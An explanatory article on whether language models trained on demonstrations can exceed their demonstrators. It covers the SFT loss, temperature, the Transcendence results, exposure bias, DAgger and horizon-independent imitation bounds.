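# Does learning from demonstrations limit a language model to its demonstrators' level?

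## What does training on demonstrations involve?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a general text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers collect prompts together with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers. A prompt paired with such an answer is a demonstration, and whoever wrote the answer is the demonstrator. SFT is widely used as the first stage in making a model follow human wishes, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), and other kinds of training often come after it. A common argument is that a model trained this way can never get better than its demonstrators. If that is right, it affects whether developers should pay people to write answers or to compare answers that a model has already written.

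### From predicting text to answering

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls these probabilities a distribution over a vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence, and feeds the result back into the model. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

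The model gets these probabilities from pretraining. Developers take an enormous body of web pages, books and code (often 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*) and adjust the model's parameters so that it puts more probability on the token that really came next. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then carries on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may well produce more quiz questions, as Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models.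 Quiz questions tend to come in lists, so the model may continue the list even if it has learned the answer.

Demonstrations teach a language model to do what a prompt asks. OpenAI's InstructGPT project hired contractors to write them, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a few. One prompt defines serendipity as events turning out well by chance and asks for a sentence that uses the word. The contractor wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." Given the same prompt, the base model GPT-3 produced three new, incorrect definitions of serendipity, each followed by the instruction to use the word in a sentence.

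### The loss

Training needs a number to push down, and that number is the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities it outputs. A token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. The less probable the model finds a token, the more that token adds. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) translates the values back into probabilities: an average loss of 2.3 per token corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165. Training on the serendipity example therefore means changing the parameters until the contractor's sentence, token by token, is less of a surprise.

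The sum usually covers only the answer's tokens. Developers leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training. The loss is otherwise the same as in pretraining, but the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) is lower and the batches are smaller. Lambert's typical figures are a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in pretraining, and batches of 256 sequences instead of one or two thousand.

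The part after the vertical bar is what the model has been given when it assigns each probability. For "Tom", that is the prompt and the contractor's own words up to that point, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to", regardless of what the model would have written itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and it means that during training the model always continues from a good beginning that somebody else wrote.

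The formula has no term for how good the answer is. Suppose the model gives "Tom" a probability of 0.02, since almost any name would fit there, and gives "of" a probability of 0.95 after "stroke". Then "Tom" adds 3.9 to the loss and "of" adds 0.05. Training therefore pushes the model much harder on the choice of name, which no reader would care about. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trains models to operate websites, likewise observes that in longer outputs, a token in the action the model executes has the same weight as a token of filler reasoning.

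The loss treats errors the same way. Another of the InstructGPT prompts asks for one good and one bad sign in a news report on the American job market. In the report, new jobless claims rose from 866,000 to 870,000, but the contractor wrote that they had risen from 860,000. The loss counts 860,000 as correct, so it penalises a model that reads the passage properly and gives most of its probability to 866,000. This was one of the problems that led Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) to look for a different objective. They argued in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that maximising the likelihood of human text does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it gives the model an incentive to put probability on every demonstration, including bad ones.

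Choosing whose answers go into the dataset affects quality, but the training loss measures only how closely the model's output resembles those answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that resemblance and quality can diverge in practice. Their models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass over the data, which is usually a sign to stop training. They trained for 16 passes anyway because human ratings of the answers kept improving, and they chose their final SFT models by a learned quality score instead of the loss.

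### Behaviour cloning

Roboticists called this procedure behaviour cloning long before anyone applied it to chatbots. In robotics, an engineer records what a human operator did in each situation and trains a controller to predict the operator's next action from the situation. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat next-token training as the same procedure and count pretraining as imitation too. In the reinforcement learning terms set out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer.

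When a language model emits a token, the next state is the old text with that token at the end, so all the randomness comes from the model's own choices. In robotics, by contrast, moving an arm may have effects that nobody planned.

SFT is behaviour cloning, so concerns from older research on behaviour cloning apply to it too, and they make up much of the case against it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) raises the concern that the model never gets to try an answer that is absent from the demonstrations and find out how good it was. The model sees only examples of what to do, so it gets no information about other answers.

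### Sampling and temperature

Training fixes the probabilities. Somebody still has to decide how to pick tokens from them, and the main setting is the temperature, $T$. The sampling program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In a simplified example, a model has written "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a" and has only three candidates for the next token. It assigns probabilities of 60% to "fortunate", 30% to "happy" and 10% to "cruel".

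| Temperature | fortunate | happy | cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

At temperature 1 the program draws from the distribution as the model learned it, so the sentence goes wrong one time in ten. At 0.5 it goes wrong about one time in fifty. Near 0 the program almost always takes the most likely token, and people use "temperature 0" to mean always taking it. Lowering the temperature favours probable words, which helps in this example because the improbable word is also the bad one, but that isn't always the case.

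Sampling temperature noticeably affects how good a model's writing looks, so a judgment of its quality is incomplete without the temperature. Stiennon and colleagues used temperature 0 for all their models in the final human evaluations because they had found that it beat higher settings. For the examples they printed, Ouyang and colleagues sampled their finished model at temperature 1 but GPT-3 at 0.7, because GPT-3 did badly at high temperatures.

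### The three-stage recipe

InstructGPT also made a particular sequence of training stages standard. Stiennon and colleagues had already used a version of it to summarise Reddit posts. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the full range of tasks customers gave GPT-3, with a team of about 40 contractors.

1. *Demonstrations.* The dataset held about 13,000 training prompts with answers by the contractors, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
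2. *Comparisons.* For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, most of which came from the fine-tuned models. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score for quality.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* On about 31,000 further prompts, with no human answers attached, the model wrote its own. The reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of stage 1.

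The second and third stages together are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one form of preference learning. Preference learning adds information about the model's own answers, including ones that no demonstrator would have written. A person can also often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either.

Lambert calls the InstructGPT recipe canonical but also describes how far practice has moved from it. Developers now run more stages with far more data, and much of the growth is in reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. Around ten thousand human-written examples could once produce a leading model. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used around a million prompts for SFT, or roughly 300 million tokens. About a year later, the demonstrations for the reasoning model Olmo 3 came to some 20 billion tokens. Strong models now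 generate most SFT answers, so the demonstrator that a model supposedly cannot surpass is often another model. Lambert sees a continuing need for human answers mainly in new or specialised work such as medicine and law.

### The claim

The argument against relying on demonstrations comes in three steps:

1. A model trained only on demonstrations cannot give better answers than its demonstrators.
2. It may well give worse ones, because when it writes it must continue from its own mistakes, and because demonstrations can train it to assert things it does not know.
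3. Developers should therefore move effort from collecting demonstrations to learning from preferences.

Verma recently argued that a model that imitates a demonstrator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". On this view, more data from the same demonstrators will not help. His evidence is a model that he fine-tuned on thousands of expert traces of people using a search engine. The people in the traces read thin results and searched again, but the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. This is one engineer's account of one system. It shows a model falling short of its demonstrators, but it doesn't show that no model could surpass them. His remedy differs slightly from step 3. He would move to rewards that a program can check, and he considers human preferences a weaker signal because the reward model that stands in for them can be fooled.

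The best-known support for step 3 is Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models, which described model samples as often competitive with what human annotators wrote. But step 3 holds only if imitation has a limit, preference learning has a higher limit or none, and the improvement is worth the resources it takes.

The phrase "the demonstrators' level" is also ambiguous. Forty contractors differ in how well they write, and each one's work varies from day to day. A model could beat the average contractor but lose to the best one, or it could beat each of them on most prompts without producing anything beyond what the group could have written between them. Anyone who says that imitation cannot exceed its source has to specify how they define the source's level and what sampling temperature the model used.

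## Why would copying demonstrators limit a model to their level?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model that imitates people can outperform all of them. They first proved, in a few lines of algebra, that it can't under certain idealised conditions.

This idealized setup has several demonstrators, called experts. Each might answer a given prompt in various ways, some more probable than others. To make a training example, someone draws a prompt, picks a demonstrator at random and records that demonstrator's answer. A scoring rule rates the quality of every possible answer, but the model never receives the scores. The model gets unlimited examples and can represent any set of probabilities, so neither data nor capacity limits it.

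### The derivation

Suppose 60% of the demonstrators' answers to some prompt begin with "Yes" and 40% with "No". A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67 on that token. A probability of 0.5 raises the loss to 0.69. A probability of 0.9 raises it to 0.98, because the model then gives a probability of only 0.1 to a word that appears in 40% of the examples. The average loss is lowest when the probability of each token matches how often the demonstrators use it at that point.

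The same holds for whole answers. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that demonstrator $i$ answers prompt $x$ with $y$. With $k$ demonstrators, the training data follow the mixture

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

and a model with probabilities $p$ has an average loss of

$$H(\bar f) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on how varied the demonstrators' answers are, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model is from the mixture. It is zero only when the two match, so the model with the lowest possible loss is an exact copy of the mixture.

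To get a model's expected quality on a prompt, multiply each answer's score by the answer's probability and add up the results. Expected quality is therefore linear in the probabilities: mix two sources in equal parts and the mixture scores halfway between them. If $R$ is expected quality averaged over the test prompts, then

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that, whatever the demonstrators are like, at least one of them does as well as the imitator or better. This is because the imitator's performance is an average of the demonstrators' performances, and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it.

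The derivation treats a whole answer as one choice, although a language model chooses each token separately. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) defend this simplification by arguing that adding a token to a text has an entirely predictable result and that rewards typically come only at the end. The simplification introduces no error if the model copies the demonstrators exactly, because multiplying the correct token probabilities gives the correct probability for the whole answer.

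Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran an experiment that comes close to these conditions. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, and gave each simulated expert a copy in which a fixed share of the facts was right and the rest were wrong at random. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs the experts produced about these facts, using 10 million paragraphs per run. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each expert had right, as the derivation predicts. But all the experts in a run were equally accurate, so we can't tell from this result whether the model is limited to the average expert's accuracy or the best expert's.

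### Three annotators

Three annotators might differ in skill, with A answering well 90% of the time, B 70% and C 50%. If each writes 100 demonstrations, the dataset holds 90 + 70 + 50 = 210 good answers out of 300. A model that copies this mixture exactly and samples at temperature 1 answers well 70% of the time, which is better than C, the same as B and worse than A.

More demonstrations from the same three people would leave the model at 70%. Replacing C with someone who answers well 80% of the time would raise it to 80%, and keeping only A's answers would raise it to 90%. Better hiring and filtering can therefore raise the limit substantially without changing the training method.

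In the same example, suppose a judge compares answers head to head, always preferring a good answer to a bad one and flipping a coin when both are good or both are bad. The model wins 40% of the time against A and 60% against C. Against a randomly chosen annotator it wins exactly 50%, because its answers and the annotators' answers come from the same distribution. So if judges find a model's samples about as good as its annotators' writing, that isn't evidence that the model has passed the best annotator, since a perfect copy would get the same result.

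### Three versions of the claim

When people say that an imitator cannot exceed its demonstrators, they may have any of three limits in mind.

| The imitator cannot do better than | Level in the example |
|---|---|
| the average demonstrator | 70% |
| the best demonstrator | 90% |
| the best answer that any demonstrator could give | 100% |

Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, the model scores exactly the demonstrators' average, 70%. It therefore can't outscore the best demonstrator, A, who scores 20 points higher. If a developer raised the model's score to 85%, it would exceed the average but still score below A. Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" only for a model that scores higher than the best demonstrator over the test prompts as a whole.

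The limit at the best available answer applies to single answers, whereas the other two apply to averages. An exact copy gives zero probability to anything that no demonstrator would write, so it can never produce an answer better than the best of theirs. But this limit would still allow a model to give that best answer every time. If A, B and C each have some chance of answering any prompt well, a model that always gave one of their good answers would score 100%, easily beating A, without writing anything that none of the three could write. Even if each made only one attempt and their failures were independent, at least one of the three would answer well 98.5% of the time, and a perfect judge could pick out that answer.

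Zhang and colleagues report models that beat their best demonstrators, but they attribute this to the removal of errors. They say this is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise. Their results therefore show that a model can exceed its best demonstrator, but not that it can exceed the best available answer.

The common term "the expert" makes the versions easy to confuse. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines it as one or more proficient agents taken together. When a single operator teaches a robot arm, the average demonstrator and the best demonstrator are the same person, so "no better than the expert" has only one meaning. When 40 contractors give demonstrations, it can mean no better than the average contractor or no better than the best one.

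### What the derivation assumes

Proposition 1 needs four conditions:

- The model copies the mixture exactly.
- The sampling program uses temperature 1.
- Chance alone decides which demonstrator answers which prompt.
- Training covers every prompt in the test.

Real training breaks all four to some degree. The consequences differ, and some of them favour the model.

#### An inexact copy

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out what happens when the copy is only approximate. Let $\epsilon$ be the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model, averaged over prompts. The model's expected quality $J$ and the demonstrations' average quality $\bar r$ then satisfy

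$$|J - \bar r| \le (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. As the copy improves, its quality closes in on the average of the data. Li and colleagues call this pull towards the average the bounded-learning effect. Their concern is with developers who keep only the answers above some quality threshold and train on those. The loss gives equal weight to everything that passes, so the model moves towards the average of the selected answers and not towards the best of them.

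For the three annotators, quality ranges from 0 to 1, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 would put the model within 10 percentage points of the average, between 60% and 80%. But $\epsilon$ covers the entire answer, so it grows with length. If an answer has 200 tokens and the mismatch adds just 0.001 to the loss on each, $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the margin is 32 percentage points either way, which is wide enough to include A's 90%. For answers of ordinary length, a mismatch that would be hard to spot on a training curve is enough to make the limit loose rather than exact.

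The inequality allows the model to land above the average as well as below it. Joshi and colleagues bound only the shortfall. Suppose that the demonstrator's way of answering is one of $|\Pi|$ possibilities that the model can represent. After training on $m$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the model falls short of the demonstrator by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}}$$

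Four times as many demonstrations halve this figure. If the demonstrator always gives the best possible answer, the shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/m$. This theory uses the demonstrator's level as the target. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the model will not be much worse than the demonstrator. They don't prove that it can't be better, except in the trivial case where the demonstrator is already perfect.

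They also show that a model can do much worse than its demonstrator when it cannot represent how the demonstrator behaves. One of their theorems covers cases like the following. A question has 20 possible answers and two candidate answer keys. The long key accepts answer 1 and ten others, and the short key accepts answer 1 and the remaining nine. The long key is the true one, and the demonstrator always writes answer 1. The model, however, can only pick a key and spread its probability evenly over the answers in it. It gives answer 1 a probability of 1/10 with the short key and 1/11 with the long key, so the short key has the lower loss and the model adopts it. The model is then right only one time in ten, because answer 1 is the only answer the keys share, and more data won't help. With longer keys, its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero. A language model is not this rigid, since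 it could put all its probability on answer 1, but the example shows that perfect demonstrations and the lowest achievable loss don't guarantee good answers.

#### A lower temperature

The program samples from the unchanged mixture only at temperature 1. Any other temperature reshapes the distribution, so the program's average score may differ from the demonstrators'.

Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, one good and one bad, and the model gives the good one a probability of 70% every time. By the temperature formula, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of good answers to 84%, and 0.25 raises it to 97%. The model overtakes A at a temperature just under 0.4, with no further training. This works only if the good answer is the more probable one. If most demonstrators make the same mistake on a prompt, a low temperature makes the model repeat it almost every time.

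Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at low temperatures can make an imitator outperform its best demonstrator, and they observed this in chess models. Developers often choose low temperatures deliberately, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they sampled at temperature 0.

#### Demonstrators who choose their prompts

Random assignment matters because it gives every demonstrator the same weight on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues noted that without random assignment, an imitator might beat the best demonstrator even at temperature 1. They left the analysis for later work, and Abreu and colleagues took it up.

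Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer well 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptographic prompts, each scores 70%. If the demonstrations are assigned to them at random, a model that copies the data exactly also scores 70%. But if each writes 90% of the demonstrations in their own field, the model answers a legal prompt as the lawyer would 90% of the time and as the cryptographer would 10% of the time, so it answers well 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time. The same holds for cryptography, so the model scores 16 points higher than either demonstrator.

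Abreu and colleagues prove a condition that any such case with two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$, has to meet:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is the expected quality of $a$'s answers to prompt $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of demonstrations for that prompt that come from $a$. The inequality requires each demonstrator to tend to write more of the answers where they are the better of the two. This is necessary for the model to beat both demonstrators, but not sufficient. Annotator A is better than C at everything, so giving A more prompts satisfies the inequality, but any share that goes to C still makes the model worse than A. Each demonstrator must also be better than the other at something.

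Experts tend to write about what they know, and developers often assign work by expertise. Lambert observes that human-written answers now matter mainly in fields such as medicine and law, where the choice of who writes which answers is far from random.

#### Prompts outside the training data

Zhang and colleagues assume that every possible prompt can appear in training and that data are unlimited, so their idealised model was trained on each test prompt many times. Real models are rarely trained on the exact prompts they receive, because people mostly type ones that no annotator saw.

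The loss constrains the model only on the prompts in the dataset. If each prompt has a single demonstration, the model reaches the lowest possible loss by reciting that demonstration word for word. The mathematical argument for a limit is therefore strongest for prompts the developer can already answer. Joshi and colleagues show that a low training loss may not determine how well the model answers new prompts. In their example, the possible answers are 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always answers 0. One rule accepts only 0 and another accepts both, so both rules fit every demonstration. A model that has minimised its loss may still answer 1 to a new prompt, even if only 0 is correct.

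The derivation doesn't rule out a model doing better on new prompts than the demonstrators would, and Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that no demonstrator could answer. They used the same kind of fictional network, but this time each expert knew only the facts in one region of it. Some questions required two facts in a row, such as naming the country of a person's birthplace. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on the experts' single facts and on 80,000 two-fact statements that each stayed within one expert's region. They then asked the model two-fact questions that crossed from one region into another, so no expert knew both of the facts needed.

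The model got 34% of these questions right. Guessing from simple patterns, such as which answer appears most often with a given relation, would score 20%, so the model gained about 14 points over guessing. Rewording the single-fact training paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it scored above 60%. This is a modest success in an artificial setting, but by combining facts that the experts held separately, the model exceeded all three versions of the limit, including the one set by the best answer any demonstrator could give.

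### Recent statements of the limit

Writers on imitation learning still state the limit as a general fact. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling" that depends on the quality of the demonstrations and remains even with perfect imitation. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a robotics survey, calls demonstrations "an upper bound that the policy cannot exceed" and concludes that going further requires some way to measure performance. Neither statement specifies whether the limit is the level of the average demonstrator, the best demonstrator or the best single demonstration.

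Li and colleagues are more careful, adding after they derive the bounded-learning effect that their analysis sets no upper bound on performance for unseen prompts. Their own method depends on the absence of such a bound. They attach a goal to each training answer, such as a request for Python code with an efficiency score above 0.82, and use the answer as an example for every threshold it meets. They still train with ordinary next-token loss. On a coding benchmark called Mercury, this raised the share of passing programs from 72% with SFT to 78%. The result shows that supervised training on scored examples can lead to different levels of performance on new prompts, depending on what the model receives along with each answer. Because it compares two training methods, it doesn't show that the model exceeded the average quality of its training answers.

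Verma states the ceiling without this qualification. He also argues that nobody can teach a model when to search again by listing cases, because no dataset contains every situation the model will face. That is a good reason to expect trouble from imitation, but it undercuts the ceiling as a strict limit. The proof requires training to cover the test prompts, and training doesn't cover the situations that worry Verma most.

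## Why can an imitator do worse once it writes from its own output?

A model can encounter text unlike its training data partway through its own answer, as well as in the prompt. Under teacher forcing, it learns to continue from the demonstrator's words, but in use it has to continue from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose a model summarising the job market report writes that new claims fell from 870,000 to 866,000, when in fact they rose, and then has to say whether this was a good or a bad sign. If no demonstration contains that error, none shows how to correct it, and the natural continuation is to call the change good news.

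A language model copies its demonstrators imperfectly. Exposure bias is the worry that small copying errors grow over the course of an answer and pull the model below the demonstrators' average. An exact copy would not have this problem, because it would make only the mistakes the demonstrators make and continue from them as they would.

### How mistakes compound

In a classical result from robotics, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length. Their argument applies to any learner that copies recorded behaviour. Suppose the task lasts $T$ steps, the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $e$ of the situations the expert meets, and a wrong step is penalised by at most 1.

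Until its first mistake, the learner is in situations the expert would also have met, so on average it has a chance $e$ of going wrong at each step. After the mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went. The training data contain nothing about such places, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of up to $T$. With $T$ chances to slip and up to $T$ lost each time, the total cost $J$ satisfies

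$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 e$$

If the imitator can get back on course, so that one slip does at most $u$ steps' worth of damage, the total extra damage is at most $uTe$. With immediate recovery, $u$ is 1 and the limit is $Te$.

If a learner slips on 1% of steps and never recovers, step $t$ is right only if all $t$ steps so far have gone well, which has probability $0.99^t$. The third column below gives the expected number of wrong steps, which is the sum of $1 - 0.99^t$ over the task.

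| Steps | Chance of no mistake at all | Wrong steps, no recovery | Wrong steps, full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 11 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 13% | 114 | 2 |

With the same 1% error rate over 100 steps, a learner gets an average of 37 steps wrong if it can't recover from a slip, and 1 if it recovers immediately. The bound $T^2e$ is 100 here, which is uninformative because only 100 steps can go wrong. The bound becomes useful at lower error rates. At 0.1%, a learner that can't recover gets about 5 steps wrong out of 100 and about 19 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

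This growth is possible but not inevitable. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give examples of it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They also point out that $u$ is small whenever the expert could take over after the learner's slip and recover within a few steps. But in the $uTe$ bound, $e$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. A low error rate on the expert's recordings doesn't guarantee a low one there, so the learner needs some training on its own mistakes to get the better bound.

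### Corrections on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to provide this training, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
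4. Add these answers to the dataset, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

The learner still only imitates. The expert gives no scores and makes no comparisons, and all that changes is which situations the dataset covers.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, where the track floats in space and a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert supplied the steering, and a linear controller learned to imitate it from a shrunken image of the screen. Each round of training added one lap, or roughly 1,000 data points. Adding more of the expert's own laps didn't help. Those laps were nearly identical, and none showed what to do when the kart was heading for the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the controller had stopped falling off.

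The second game, Super Mario Bros., shows the gap in the data more clearly. The expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The imitator sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle, because no recording showed Mario in that position. More recordings of the same kind did not improve its performance. DAgger did collect examples from that position, and its best controller got about 3,000 units through stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

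The third task is the closest to writing text. The learner had to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Adding the previous letter as an input, but training only with correct previous letters (teacher forcing), gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain from DAgger is small, and Ross and colleagues note that the learner's own output made up only a small part of its input. When a language model writes a long answer, its own output soon makes up most of its input.

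DAgger is awkward to use with human writers. An annotator would have to read the model's half-finished answers, including the bad ones, and say how each should continue. That is slower and less natural than writing a good answer from scratch, and the annotator would have to do it again each time the model changes.

### Does the shortfall have to grow with length?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound need not apply to models trained with the loss that language models use. For years, that bound had been the standard reason to distrust plain imitation on long tasks.

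The older analysis counts mistakes per step and then multiplies by $T$ twice. Foster and colleagues instead measure the share of whole answers that contain any departure from the expert. If that share is 5%, the model can't lose more than 5% of the score range, however long the answers are, because the other 95% are exactly what the expert would have written. The expert's text and the model's are the same up to the first departure, so a model that rarely departs from the expert on the expert's text departs just as rarely when it writes its own.

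The SFT loss is suited to controlling this share because it adds up over the whole answer. For an expert who always responds to the same situation in the same way, Foster and colleagues prove that after $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{model}) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected quality instead of cost, $R$ is the highest total score an answer can get, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of ways of behaving that the model can represent. The length $T$ doesn't appear. If slips are independent, keeping departures to 5% of answers requires a slip rate of about 1 in 2,000 tokens for answers of 100 tokens, and about 1 in 20,000 for answers of 1,000. The theorem implies that the same number of demonstrations can be enough for both lengths.

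That depends on several conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Theorists call this realizability.
- The complexity of what it has to learn must not grow with length. Sharing parameters across positions helps, and transformers do share them.
- The score must be for the answer as a whole. If every step earns its own score, the total at stake grows with $T$, and so does the possible shortfall.

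People don't always answer the same prompt the same way, and Foster and colleagues analyze this case separately. The shortfall then shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it still doesn't depend on length if each answer gets a single score. If every step is scored, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$ again, and asking the expert for corrections during training doesn't help in the worst case.

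Under the same conditions, no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can beat plain imitation in every case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already proved a similar result for tasks with a limited number of states, showing that querying the expert doesn't improve the worst case. It describes the $T^2$ growth as an inability to recover after a mistake.

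The theorem is consistent with what Ross and colleagues found in their games. A linear controller with a 25-by-19-pixel input probably can't represent a human kart driver, so the first condition fails. But the theorem shows that length alone doesn't explain their results.

#### Four experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training one neural network to imitate another with the same architecture, which guarantees that the imitator can represent its expert. They varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking stick figure and for the Atari game Beamrider. As the task got longer, the imitator's shortfall barely changed in walking and shrank slightly in Beamrider. In a toy driving task, it grew slightly.

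In the fourth task, which resembled a language task, a small GPT-2-type transformer had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that each bracket closed in the right order. For example, "([()]){}" is valid, but "([)]" is not. The expert was a network trained to do this, and the imitator learned from its output. In this task, the shortfall did increase with length.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to the second condition. Longer strings require keeping track of more, so the expert's behaviour becomes harder to represent, and a rough measure of complexity based on the size of the network's weights rose along with the shortfall. In the driving task, the measure rose much less. The results fit this explanation, but the measure is only a proxy for the quantity in the theorem, and the evidence comes from just two tasks. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because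 if longer answers are also more complicated, imitators will do worse on them whether or not mistakes compound.

### When the model cannot represent its demonstrator

The condition that the model can represent its expert is the hardest one to defend for language models, because their demonstrators are people or other models that may be many times larger. Without it, the theory's guarantees are much weaker. If even the best imitator available to the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $e$ of situations, training that only counts disagreements can again leave the model's score below the expert's by on the order of $RTe$, or $T^2e$ when every step is scored. More demonstrations won't remove this gap, because it comes from the model and not from a lack of data. Foster and colleagues can keep length out of the result only by assuming that the best available imitator is close to the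 expert in a stricter sense that applies to whole answers.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines how much a better training method could help in this situation. Next-token training can leave a model further from the demonstrator than the best model it could have been, by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. According to the paper, any method that runs in reasonable time is unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case, though ordinary text may be easier. The paper leaves open whether a learner could overcome this limit by questioning the expert during training.

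Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested language models directly on both sides of this line. To get an expert that the student could certainly represent, they took a small model and improved it with reinforcement learning. They then went back to the original model and trained it on the improved model's answers. They did this for three kinds of problem:

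- Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number using each given number once (to make 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1, for instance, 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) works)
- GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems
- DeepScaleR, a set of harder mathematics problems, with tests that included questions from the AIME competition

In all three, SFT brought the student up to its expert's level. Training on the student's own output, with the expert's feedback, gave no further gain in accuracy and was no faster. If mistakes compounded seriously, the effect should have shown up here, since training on the harder problems allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

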